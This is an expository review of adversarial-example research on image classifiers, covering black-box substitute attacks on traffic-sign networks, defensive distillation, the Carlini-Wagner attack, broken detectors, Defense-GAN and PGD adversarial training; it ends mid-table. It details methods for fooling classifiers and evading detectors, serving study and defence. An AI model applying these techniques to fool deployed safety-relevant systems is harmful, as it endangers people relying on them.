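Papernot and colleagues opened the paper with two pictures of a stop sign. A network had classified the first correctly and the altered one as a yield sign, and the researchers imagined an autonomous car making the same mistake. A misread stop sign could hurt someone, so the danger is easier to see than with a misread MNIST digit. They cautioned that a car might have safeguards, such as a map of known stop signs, and that nobody yet knew whether altering the sign itself would fool the network. Camera quality, image compression and changing viewing angles might all stop the attack from working.

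GTSRB was also a harder test than MNIST but still small enough for quick experiments. Its images are in colour, and its 43 classes give an untargeted attacker 42 possible wrong answers instead of nine. Hosseini and colleagues used the same two datasets the following year, also with self-driving cars in mind, and by then black-box papers regularly used traffic signs alongside digits.

For the sign experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained the target themselves on 35,000 GTSRB images resized to 32×32 pixels. They trained two substitutes starting from the first 1,000 images of the test set and a third starting from the first 500. After six rounds, the first two had a clean accuracy of 71.42% and the third had 60.12%. At ε = 0.3, at least 98.98% of the examples fooled the substitute used to make them, and between 64.24% and 69.03% fooled the target. The third substitute did at least as well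 as the others, despite its lower accuracy and fewer starting images.

If the collection doubled in every round, as it did for the digits, 1,000 seeds became 64,000 queries, nearly twice the number of images used to train the target. An attacker who could collect and label 35,000 sign photographs would not need the target's answers, but most would find it much easier to send 64,000 automated queries. Papernot and colleagues concede that so many queries might not escape detection in some settings.

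The paper does not give the target's accuracy on unaltered signs, so readers cannot tell how much of the 64.24% to 69.03% the network would have misclassified without the attack. For a good network of this kind, it would be only a few percentage points.

### Does ε = 0.3 mean the same for a sign as for a digit?

Papernot and colleagues report that, for limits below 0.3, sign examples transferred more often than digit examples with the same ε. They attribute this to the almost fourfold perturbation that the same ε applies to the larger sign images. (At ε = 0.3 itself the order is reversed, with 78.72% to 84.24% for digits.)

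The L2 ratio, however, is only √(3072/784) ≈ 1.98, and by L∞ there is no difference. A perturbation that is bigger in this sense doesn't cover up more of the picture, because enlarging an image while keeping its typical brightness increases the L2 lengths of the image and the perturbation by the same factor. More inputs can still help an attacker, because many small changes can add up in the classifier's score, but how much they help depends on the network's learned weights.

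A more basic difficulty is that the paper does not specify which pixel scale ε refers to. The MNIST pixels ran from 0 to 1, but the sign classifier received standardised values, z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the pixel value, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation. For the signs, ε could refer to x or z, but z is the more natural reading because it is the classifier's input. A change of 0.3 in z is a change of only 0.3σ in x.

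Suppose that σ is 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, a value picked here only for illustration. Ignoring clipping, the perturbations then compare as follows:

| Every number changed by ε = 0.3 | Largest change, 0-to-1 scale | L2 length, 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| Sign, if ε refers to x | 0.3 | 16.6 |
| Sign, if ε refers to z | 0.075 | 4.2 |

On the second reading, the sign gets half as much perturbation as the digit by L2, rather than twice as much. This does not depend on the illustrative value, because numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, and even σ = 0.5 would give an L2 length of only 8.3. If ε refers to z, the researchers' explanation for the better transfer fails, but their attack on signs is stronger than the shared figure of 0.3 suggests. Their claim that people can hardly see the changes would also be easier to accept, although they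 report no test of it with human viewers.

The two experiments also used different substitutes and numbers of queries, and the researchers attacked MetaMind's unknown network for digits but their own network for signs. Some sign classes, such as the speed limits, are also easily confused. Because of these differences, nobody could isolate the effect of image size from this comparison, even if the scale were certain.

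### How blind the experiments were

Papernot and colleagues describe the MetaMind test as the first correctly blinded experiment on adversarial examples as a security risk. They did not know the network's design or how the service had trained it, so they could not have tuned the substitute to match. They had uploaded the training data themselves, although the results with the trackpad digits show that an attacker does not need any of it. The same applies to the Amazon and Google classifiers, which the researchers had set up on commercial services for the experiment and which no company was using to make decisions.

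For traffic signs, the researchers simulated a black box by designing and training the target themselves, then attacking it using only the labels it returned. All three substitutes resembled the target, with two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. Because a substitute's design mattered so much on MNIST, the traffic-sign results may be somewhat better than an attacker who didn't know the target's design would have obtained.

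The researchers also omitted a simple control, sending the target model images with random noise of the same size. Adding a random pattern of +0.3 and −0.3 would have shown how many mistakes came from the size of the change and how many from its direction. The random sign patterns in their chi-square test do not serve as this control, because the researchers never added them to images.

Other results on digits make it unlikely that noise explains the attack. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that random noise does far less damage than a well-aimed perturbation. In the nine-substitute comparison, all the perturbations had the same ε, but transfer ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%. Unless the weakest substitute's perturbations did worse than random noise, the direction of the perturbation must account for at least 32 points of the best result.

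There is no similar clue for signs. Transfer rates from the three sign substitutes differed by less than five points. This could mean that the three attacks were equally good, or that the target makes many mistakes on any image altered this much. The second explanation seems less likely, especially if ε refers to z, but the published numbers do not exclude it.

### An attacker who never queries the target

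Hosseini and colleagues tried the attack with even less access. Their "blind" attacker trains a substitute on a few correctly labelled images, makes adversarial examples, and sends them to a target he has never queried. He has 150 digits or 250 signs, including those set aside for validation. Of the 250 signs, 150 are for training, fewer than four per class.

The researchers attacked ordinary convolutional networks, two versions with adversarial training, and classifiers they had set up on Amazon's and Microsoft's services. They shrank the GTSRB images to 28×28 pixels and removed the colour, so signs and digits both had 784 inputs.

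| Target | Clean accuracy on MNIST | Clean accuracy on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.35% | 97.77% |
| With adversarial training, L0 | 98.81% | 97.05% |
| With adversarial training, L∞ | 99.39% | 96.80% |
| Amazon | 92.00% | 72.81% |
| Microsoft | 97.73% | 85.76% |

The main attack adapts FGSM to the L0 measure. For each pixel, it multiplies the gradient by the largest change that would raise the loss, all the way to black or white. It then makes the most damaging of these changes, altering 2.5% to 20% of the pixels (20 to 157). At the upper end of that range, the perturbations are easy to see.

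Examples transferred to both the commercial and the local classifiers, generally more often for digits than for signs. Papernot and colleagues had seen an advantage for signs at small limits, but it did not appear here, where digit and sign images had the same number of inputs. This is only weak support for the view that image size mattered in Papernot and colleagues' experiment, because Hosseini and colleagues had also removed the colour and used a different attack.

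A targeted version of the attack also worked on digits, reaching 66% transfer to the ordinary network by changing 10% of the pixels and 78% by changing 20%. Hosseini and colleagues call this significantly better than the 55.53% that Papernot and colleagues obtained by changing 28.57% of the pixels. The figures are hard to compare. Papernot and colleagues averaged over several substitutes, including the weak ones without convolutional layers, and counted examples that had failed on the substitute, while Hosseini and colleagues' attacker sends only those that succeeded.

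Two features of the sign experiment favour the attacker. First, Amazon's classifier got 27% of unaltered signs wrong, so an untargeted attack on it would have looked fairly successful without changing anything. Targeted attacks rarely transferred to it, perhaps because such an erratic classifier is hard to push toward a chosen label. Second, the attacker's images came from a randomly split validation set, so they almost certainly included frames of physical signs that also appeared in the target's training data. A real attacker with 250 photographs of other signs might do worse.

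### Training a classifier to refuse

Hosseini and colleagues also propose a defence. They argue that an example made for a substitute acts on the target like a noisy version of one made for the target itself. Ordinary classifiers give such noisy versions the same label, so the example transfers. The defence adds a class called NULL, meaning "not a valid input", and trains the classifier to assign inputs to it more readily as the perturbation grows.

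Training starts with one pass over clean images. The researchers then attack the validation images one pixel at a time until each label changes, and record how many pixels that took. If a fraction p of the images change label within a given number of pixels, p becomes the NULL probability for perturbations of that size. The network then trains on a mixture of clean and altered images. For an altered image, the desired output is p for NULL and q(1 − p) for the correct class, with the remainder shared among the wrong classes. On MNIST q was 0.9, so for a perturbation that changes 60% of the labels, the network should give a probability of 0.6 to NULL, 0.36 to the correct digit and a total of 0.04 to the nine wrong digits.

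The defended network had a clean accuracy of 99.46% on MNIST and 97.37% on GTSRB, close to the undefended scores. None of the adversarial digits tested transferred to it. Transfer on signs was near zero for L0 attacks and below 10% for L∞ attacks. The network usually labelled signs with small perturbations correctly and rejected those with large ones as NULL, but it sometimes mislabelled signs in between. Querying the network helped the attacker little, because most of the answers were NULL.

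These rates count every rejection as a failed attack. That is reasonable for a bank, where a clerk can look at a rejected cheque, but more doubtful for a car, since an attacker who wants a stop sign ignored may be satisfied if the classifier refuses to read it. Hosseini and colleagues propose that the car should then alert the driver, which assumes that a driver is ready to take over. They tested only transfer attacks, so the results do not show what an attacker with the defended network's weights could do.

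Some black-box attacks work directly on the target instead of relying on transfer, so blocking transfer would not stop them. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) describes attacks that search for a perturbation without using gradients. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, using the target's labels to keep it misclassified. Its tests used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 250 from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

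A service can also look for suspicious queries, as Papernot and colleagues had suggested. Juuti and colleagues first strengthened the substitute attack, mainly by choosing training settings more carefully and generating better queries. This raised transfer by up to 29 to 44 percentage points on their two datasets, though their attacker also knew the design of the target network. Seeing probabilities improved transfer further, but labels alone were enough to make an accurate copy. Their detector, PRADA, checks a customer's successive queries together and raises an alarm when their distribution departs from the roughly normal (bell-shaped) pattern of ordinary use. It caught every earlier attack of this type that they tested, with no false alarms. It does not protect against Hosseini and colleagues' blind attacker, who trains the substitute without sending any queries.

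## Defences that worked on digits and failed elsewhere, 2016 to 2018

Hosseini and colleagues' NULL class was one of several defences from this period that did very well on MNIST. Most of the others failed when they faced attacks designed specifically against them (adaptive attacks) or were tested on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

### Defensive distillation

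A classification network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and its last step turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, the probability of that class is

Fᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …).

The constant T, called the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities. With two classes whose logits are 5 apart, the less likely class has a probability of 0.7% at T = 1 and 49% at T = 100.

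Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used the temperature to train a network in two rounds:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image. An untidy 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities, at the same temperature.
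4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" (2016) proposed training a second network on the class probabilities produced by a first, softened by a temperature T. These graded labels were expected to discourage overconfident predictions and make the network less sensitive to small changes in the image. The paper tested this with a saliency-map attack on 100 MNIST digits, aiming each at all nine wrong classes and changing at most 112 pixels. The attack reached its target in 95.89% of the 900 attempts against an ordinary network, but in only 0.45%, or four attempts, against a network distilled at T = 100. On CIFAR-10 the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST at T = 20.

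The gradients also seemed to support the idea. On CIFAR-10, 7,908 of the 10,000 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ after distillation at temperature T = 100, compared with 8 for the ordinary network.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attributed these tiny gradients to the size of the distilled network's logits. During training, the logits are divided by a temperature of 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the temperature returns to 1, logits that would have been 5 apart are 500 apart, and the less likely class has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds both that probability and the gradient to zero, so an attack that relies on the gradient cannot determine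 how to change the image. Multiplying every logit by the same number does not change which one is largest, so adversarial examples can still exist even though the attack cannot find them.

Carlini and Wagner therefore divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient, and simplified how the saliency-map attack ranks pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits against a network distilled at T = 100, changing 36.4 pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network, changing 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner concede the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

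### The Carlini and Wagner attack

That repair worked against one defence. In Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) the same two researchers developed a stronger targeted attack for general use, again assuming full knowledge of the network. It looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1,

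where t is the target class, Zᵢ is the logit of class i, and

f(x′) = max(largest Zᵢ(x′) among the other classes − Z_t(x′), −κ).

Suppose an altered 3 has a logit of 9 for "3" and 4 for the target "7". Then f is 9 − 4 = 5, and it falls to 0 when the two logits are equal. With κ = 0, f can go no lower, but with κ = 20 the attack can keep lowering f until the target leads by 20, which gives an example that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

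The constant c sets how much a wrong label is worth relative to distance. If it is too small, the best solution is to leave the image alone. If it is too large, the attack reaches the target by a needlessly long route. Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search for the smallest c that works, with 10,000 gradient steps in each round, or up to 200,000 steps per image where FGSM takes one. (In Szegedy and colleagues' formula, c multiplied the distance instead.)

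With logits, a single c can work throughout the search, because logits change almost linearly between the original image and the nearest adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues had used the training loss, which depends on probabilities. Near the original image, the target's probability is almost zero and barely responds to small changes, so the search makes progress only if c is very large. Closer to the decision boundary, the probability changes quickly, and the same c makes the distance term negligible. For one loss of this kind, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, a ratio of roughly half a million. Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f and ranked the training loss last.

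The attack keeps pixels in range by writing each altered pixel as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over w. The other two norms need some extra machinery, because neither works well with gradient descent:

- For L0, the attack runs the L2 version, finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the result, and restores that pixel for good. It repeats this until it can no longer reach the target with the pixels that remain.
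- For L∞, a penalty on the largest change would affect only one pixel at a time, and the search would swing back and forth between pixels. The attack instead penalises every change above a threshold τ, and lowers τ by 10% whenever all the changes fit under it.

The table gives the average perturbation for a randomly chosen target class, over the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. Every attempt succeeded. The first 1,000 MNIST images come from the easier half of that test set.

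| Network | L0, pixels | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 16 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| MNIST, distilled at T = 100 | 19 | 2.2 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 13 | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled at T = 100 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.023 |

Older attacks did worse on the ordinary MNIST network. The saliency-map attack changed at least 45 pixels on average. FGSM reached the random target only 42% of the time, and its successful perturbations had an average L∞ size of 0.26. The average L2 distance also depended on the target, ranging from 1.36 for the easiest wrong digit to 2.60 for the hardest. All these perturbation sizes are upper limits on the smallest perturbation that would work.

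Distillation raised the L2 distance that the new L2 attack needed by 25% on MNIST and by 82% on CIFAR-10. Even after that increase, the CIFAR-10 distance was only 0.60, which over an image's 3,072 values is a typical change of about three steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Raising the distillation temperature T did not help either. The success rate of Papernot and colleagues' attack had fallen steadily as T rose, from 91% at T = 1 to 0.45% at T = 100, but the distance the new attack needed on MNIST was practically uncorrelated with T (correlation −0.05).

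Carlini and Wagner then broke distillation a second way, without using the distilled network's gradients. They made high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on the distilled one. Essentially all of them transferred at κ = 40, whereas κ = 20 was enough between two ordinary networks. FGSM still fails against distilled networks even when the logits are divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

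### Ten detection methods

If a network cannot classify adversarial examples correctly, it might at least recognise and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods from seven recent papers against three attackers:

- The unaware attacker (zero knowledge) makes examples for the classifier and does not know that a detector exists.
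- The fully informed attacker (perfect knowledge) has the detector's weights as well and tries to fool both programs at once.
- The partly informed attacker (limited knowledge) knows which method the defender uses and how the training worked, but does not have the trained detector or its exact training data. He builds his own copy and relies on transfer.

All three used the L2 attack. Without a detector, the average distance on MNIST was 2.05. The table shows the distances the fully informed attacker needed and the detection rates for the attacker who was unaware of the detector.

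| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 98.5% caught; distance 2.26 | 70% caught with 40% false alarms; distance up by less than 5% |
| Separate detector network | 98% caught; distance 2.31 | Much the same as the extra class |
| Detector network reading inner layers | Not designed for MNIST | 81% caught with 28% false alarms; distance 0.227, up from 0.169 |
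| Principal components of the image | Worked against the unaware attacker only | No detectable signal |
| Classifier restricted to leading components | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network | Not tested |
| Principal components of inner layers | 62% caught with 37% false alarms | 56% caught with 40% false alarms |
| Statistical test on whole sets of images | Missed a set of 100 | Missed a set of 10,000 |
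| Kernel density | Worked against the unaware attacker; distance 3.81 | Failed against the unaware attacker |
| Dropout randomness | 75% caught; distance 3.68 | 95% caught; distance 1.1, about five times the usual |
| Blurring the image first | 80% of examples stopped working; no extra distance | Not given |

Several of the detectors did very well in their original tests because those tests used weak attacks. The detector based on the network's inner layers caught 99% of examples made with FGSM or the saliency-map attack, but against the stronger attack its false alarm rate was too high to be usable, even when the attacker did not know about the detector.

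Carlini and Wagner fooled a classifier and a separate detector together by merging them into one classifier with an eleventh class, "adversarial". Let D be the detector's output, positive when it flags an image as adversarial, and let M be the largest of the ten ordinary logits. The eleventh logit is (D + 1)·M. If M is 8, a D of 0.5 makes the eleventh logit 12 and the merged classifier rejects the image, while a D of −0.5 makes it 4 and the image passes. The attacker can run the ordinary attack on the merged classifier, aiming at one of the ten real classes, and each success fools both programs. This worked every time against the separate detector network, and the distance from the original image rose by only about an eighth.

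The partly informed attacker did almost as well. Carlini and Wagner gave half the MNIST training data to the defender and half to the attacker. The attacker's examples transferred 98% of the time both without a detector, at an average distance of 5.1, and with the extra "adversarial" class, at 5.3. These distances are larger than those in the table because the attacker used high-confidence examples, which transfer better.

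### The blank border of MNIST

A detector based on principal component analysis is the clearest case of one that learned about the dataset but nothing general about adversarial examples. Principal component analysis describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns, called components, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. The first components capture the broad differences between images, and the last ones capture variation that hardly ever occurs. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported that adversarial examples use the late components more than natural images do.

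Carlini and Wagner saw the same thing on MNIST. Natural and adversarial digits were alike on the leading components and very different on the late ones. But they then looked at what the late components were. MNIST's creators had placed each small digit in the middle of a larger grid, so many pixels near the edge are zero in almost every image. The last 74 of the 784 components together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images, and they consist mostly of those edge pixels. (Carlini and Wagner give the digits' size before centring as 24×24 pixels instead of 20×20.)

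The usual attack makes slight changes all over the image, including at the border. A person cannot see a border pixel change from 0 to 0.001, but the change stands out clearly against training images in which that pixel never varies. The detector was in effect checking whether the margin was blank. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank margin, and the same analysis showed no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images in that dataset.

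Even on MNIST, an attacker who knows about the detector can evade it by leaving the image border unchanged. Carlini and Wagner restricted the perturbation to the leading components, so the later ones kept their natural values, and the detector did not flag the resulting examples.

Another of the ten methods shows that attackers do not need the late principal components, and that avoiding them does not make the attack much harder. Bhagoji and colleagues had proposed discarding these components before classification, which forces every attacker to work with the leading ones. For a simple network without convolutional layers, keeping only 25 components nearly tripled the size of the change an attacker needed to make, but that network was still easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network with no defence. When Carlini and Wagner applied the same step to a convolutional network, it added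 no robustness.

### Kernel density and dropout

Two detectors by Feinman and colleagues did better, though one did so only on digits. The kernel-density detector compares the output of the network's last hidden layer with the outputs for training images that have the predicted label, and accepts the image if enough of them are close by. An adversarial 3 labelled "7" should produce an output with few real 7s nearby.

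On MNIST the detector caught adversarial examples from an attacker unaware of it. A fully informed attacker had to add a second penalty to the attack, which fell to zero only when the altered image scored as more typical than half the training images. This raised the average distance between the original and altered images from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10 the detector was useless even against an unaware attacker. In 80% of cases the adversarial example scored as more natural than the original photograph.

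Carlini and Wagner suggest that the detector works on digits because it is close to a nearest-neighbour classifier, and that related methods were already known to resist attack on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues' RBF network works on a similar principle.

The dropout detector runs the network on each image many times (30 in this test), with different random units switched off. A natural image should get nearly the same answer each time, while an adversarial example close to a decision boundary may not. The detector rejects images whose answers vary too much. On MNIST, it caught 96% of the examples from FGSM and the saliency-map attack, with under 1% false alarms. It caught 75% of the examples from the stronger attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

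Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it, with a merged classifier, left 60% of the examples detected. The measure of variation depended on probabilities instead of logits, which brought back the problem of finding a workable c. They succeeded by fixing several random versions of the network and attacking all of them together, which fooled the defence 98% of the time. The distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10. (They call 3.68 the largest distance that any of the ten methods required, but their own figure for kernel density is 3.81.)

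Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they tested that they had not completely broken. To defeat it, an adversarial example must fool many random versions of a network, which requires about as much robustness as transferring to a different network. Transferable examples on CIFAR-10 need roughly four times the usual distance from the original image, which explains most of dropout's gain on that dataset. Dropout made attacks harder, but Carlini and Wagner still judged a perturbation of 1.1 on a CIFAR-10 photograph to be imperceptible.

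### Defense-GAN

In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) tried to remove the perturbation before classification. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator G, learns to turn a short list of random numbers z into images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. To classify an image x, the defence searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖², using 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting points. It then classifies G(z) instead of x. If the generator can produce only natural-looking digits, G(z) should show the same digit without the perturbation.

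The reported results on MNIST were excellent. Under a white-box FGSM attack at ε = 0.3, four classifiers had accuracies between 2.2% and 33.1% without the defence and between 95.6% and 98.9% with it. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack the defended accuracies were 91.6% to 98.9%. Samangouei and colleagues argued that white-box attacks would struggle because the attacker has to trace the gradient back through all 200 steps of the search. (They also describe defensive distillation as effective against white-box attacks and cite Carlini and Wagner, who had found the opposite.)

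In their own tables, all four classifiers were less accurate under a black-box attack than under a white-box one. Accuracy was 88.4% to 93.6% when the attacker used FGSM at the same ε on a substitute model, without access to the defended classifier. A white-box attacker can also use any black-box attack, so he should never do worse. If he does, his attack is probably failing for technical reasons. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this pattern as a symptom of a defence that hides its gradients.

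Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN on MNIST because it had not been claimed to work on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset. They searched the generator's outputs and found images that were close to real digits but were misclassified. A perfect version of the defence would leave such an image unchanged, because the generator can produce it, so in principle the defence offers no protection against it.

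The actual search, however, is imperfect and often returns a slightly different image, which spoils the attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran the defence normally to get the classifier's output, but computed the gradient as if the defence returned its input unchanged. This is roughly true, since G(z) is meant to resemble x, and it lets the gradient calculation skip the 200 steps. The attack succeeded 45% of the time, leaving an accuracy of 55%.

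The reported L2 limit was 0.005 after dividing by the number of pixels. If that means the L2 length divided by 784, the limit was about 3.9, around twice the average distance that fooled Carlini and Wagner's undefended networks. So Defense-GAN retained some protection against a fairly large perturbation, though far less than its first evaluation had suggested. Some of that protection seems to exist only because its search is inaccurate, and a better attack might remove it.

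### What a result on digits is worth

These cases suggest that success on MNIST alone is weak evidence for a defence, while failure on MNIST is strong evidence against it.

Carlini and Wagner found that detectors originally tested only on MNIST typically did not yield an accurate classifier on CIFAR-10, missed even FGSM examples there, or were weaker than the other methods. The border-pixel detector shows how this can happen even when the experiment on digits is sound.

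A defence that fails on MNIST should not be expected to work on images that are harder to defend, because digits give a defender several advantages. Their pixels are nearly black or white, and their margins are blank. Even an undefended network is harder to fool on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, since the attack needs an L2 perturbation about five times as large (1.76 against 0.33).

A defence could still fail on digits and work on photographs if it relied on something that digits lack, such as colour, texture or fine detail. Dropout comes closest to this pattern, since it caught more attacks on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST and raised the required distance by a factor of five on CIFAR-10 but only 1.8 on MNIST. A researcher who kept only the defences that at least doubled the distance on MNIST would have discarded the one with the best CIFAR-10 result of the ten. Distillation also gave a larger proportional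 gain on CIFAR-10, although it was a poor defence on both datasets.

None of these methods is a true counterexample, meaning a defence that fails only on digits, because the fully informed attacker also beat every one that Carlini and Wagner tested on CIFAR-10. But they are a weak test, since a set of defences that all fail on photographs cannot include a counterexample. Athalye and colleagues also examined two defences designed for larger photographs, one that randomly resizes and pads the image and one that rebuilds it from patches of clean images. Both use detail that a 28×28 digit hardly has, and both fell to 0% accuracy on ImageNet.

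The second half of the rule therefore depends on why a defence failed. Distillation was meant to protect any network, and it failed on MNIST because it hid the gradient, a flaw unrelated to digits that it also had on CIFAR-10. Failure on MNIST is strong evidence against a defence with this kind of flaw, but much weaker evidence against one that needs the detail of a photograph to work.

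## Digit classifiers trained to resist attack, 2017 to 2020

Adversarial training was the only defence of this period that kept most of its reported accuracy on MNIST when researchers attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used a much stronger attack and defined the goal of training as performing well against an attacker.

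### The min-max formulation

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss on the training images low. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that keep it low after an attacker has changed every image in the most damaging way the size limit allows:

minimise over θ the average over all (x, y) of [max J(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε].

The attacker solves the maximisation inside the brackets, and the defender solves the minimisation around it. Globerson and Roweis's game, in which the attacker deletes pixels, had the same structure.

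A low enough value inside the brackets guarantees that no attack within the limit can change the label. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the worst loss for an image is below log 2, about 0.69, then p stays above one half for every permitted perturbation, so the correct label remains the most probable. Establishing this requires finding the worst perturbation or proving a limit on its effect, which is hard for a neural network.

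### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues approximate the worst perturbation with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a small version of the FGSM step:

1. Start from the original image and add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
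4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. If it is below 0 or above 1, move it back into range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

(The attack climbs the loss. The name comes from treating this as descent on the negative loss.)

The MNIST experiments used ε = 0.3, α = 0.01 and 40 steps. A pixel that starts at 0.6 can move anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, and if a step takes it to 0.91, the projection returns it to 0.9. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, whereas FGSM moves the full 0.3 at once, using a gradient that may no longer point the right way after the image has changed that much.

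To train the network, they run PGD on each image in a batch and then update the weights using only the altered images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues kept half of the loss on clean images. Danskin's theorem justifies the update, because it implies that if δ is the worst perturbation for the current weights, a weight change that lowers the loss at x + δ also lowers the inner maximum. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither condition holds here, but in practice the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily. Each update requires 40 extra gradient computations per image.

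PGD could miss the worst perturbation. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several test images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The experiment does not rule out a rare, much worse perturbation that PGD almost never reaches.

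Two of their other findings help explain why earlier adversarial training had protected so little. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε learned to resist only those examples. A wide CIFAR-10 network trained this way classified 95.1% of FGSM examples correctly but 0.0% of PGD examples. Network size also mattered, since small MNIST networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn to classify clean digits.

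### Robust accuracy on digits and photographs

The table shows Mądry and colleagues' results for their main networks. The MNIST limit is 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. The CIFAR-10 limit is 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
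| Strongest PGD tested | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 random starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| Strongest transfer attack tested | 95.4% | 64.2% |

An ordinary network with the same design had 99.2% clean accuracy on MNIST and 6.4% under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network fell from 95.2% to 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD. Adversarial training helped a great deal on both datasets, but the MNIST network kept twice the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 one against perturbations almost ten times as large. The training lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points on MNIST, compared with about 8 on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but far from satisfactory, and expected larger networks to improve it.

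### The MNIST challenge

Many defences had seemed to work until others attacked them, so the team invited attacks on a network of this kind. Each competitor in *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. The organisers released the design and training code but at first kept the weights secret, so competitors had to rely on attacks transferring from other networks.

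Transfer attacks lowered accuracy only slightly. The organisers' first entries left the network with between 96.08% and 97.79% accuracy. Florian Tramèr reduced accuracy to 93.54% by running PGD against three adversarially trained copies of the network together, and in September 2017 an attack that uses a generative network to make the perturbations reduced it to 92.76%.

The organisers published the weights that October and opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks. Among its first entries, one run of 100-step PGD left 92.52% accuracy, and the best of 50 random starts left 89.62%. Over the next four years researchers added twelve better attacks, and the lowest accuracy, from August 2021, is 88.00%. Those twelve attacks found successful perturbations for only 162 more images in 10,000, whereas a single follow-up paper had broken defensive distillation.

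The 88.00% is still an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, and combining the best perturbation from each entry might lower it slightly. But the challenge is good evidence that the result at ε = 0.3 did not depend on a weak attack.

### What the robust network learned

Mądry and colleagues looked inside the network to see how it resisted. Its first layer had 32 filters, and adversarial training had left only three in use. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it no longer combined neighbouring pixels at all. It computed

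ReLU(αx − β)

for each pixel x, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and α and β are learned constants. The output is zero for every pixel below β/α, however the attacker moves it, as long as it stays below that threshold. The first layer had in effect become three copies of the image with different thresholds.

One such filter protects only the dark pixels, because its output still varies for bright ones, but two filters with different thresholds can protect both. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, later layers can compute ReLU(x − 0.4) − ReLU(x − 0.6), which is 0 for every x below 0.4 and 0.2 for every x above 0.6.

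This works on MNIST because most pixels are close to 0 or 1. The simplest version rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 with a single cut at 0.5:

| Original pixel | Values the attacker can reach at ε = 0.3 | After a cut at 0.5 |
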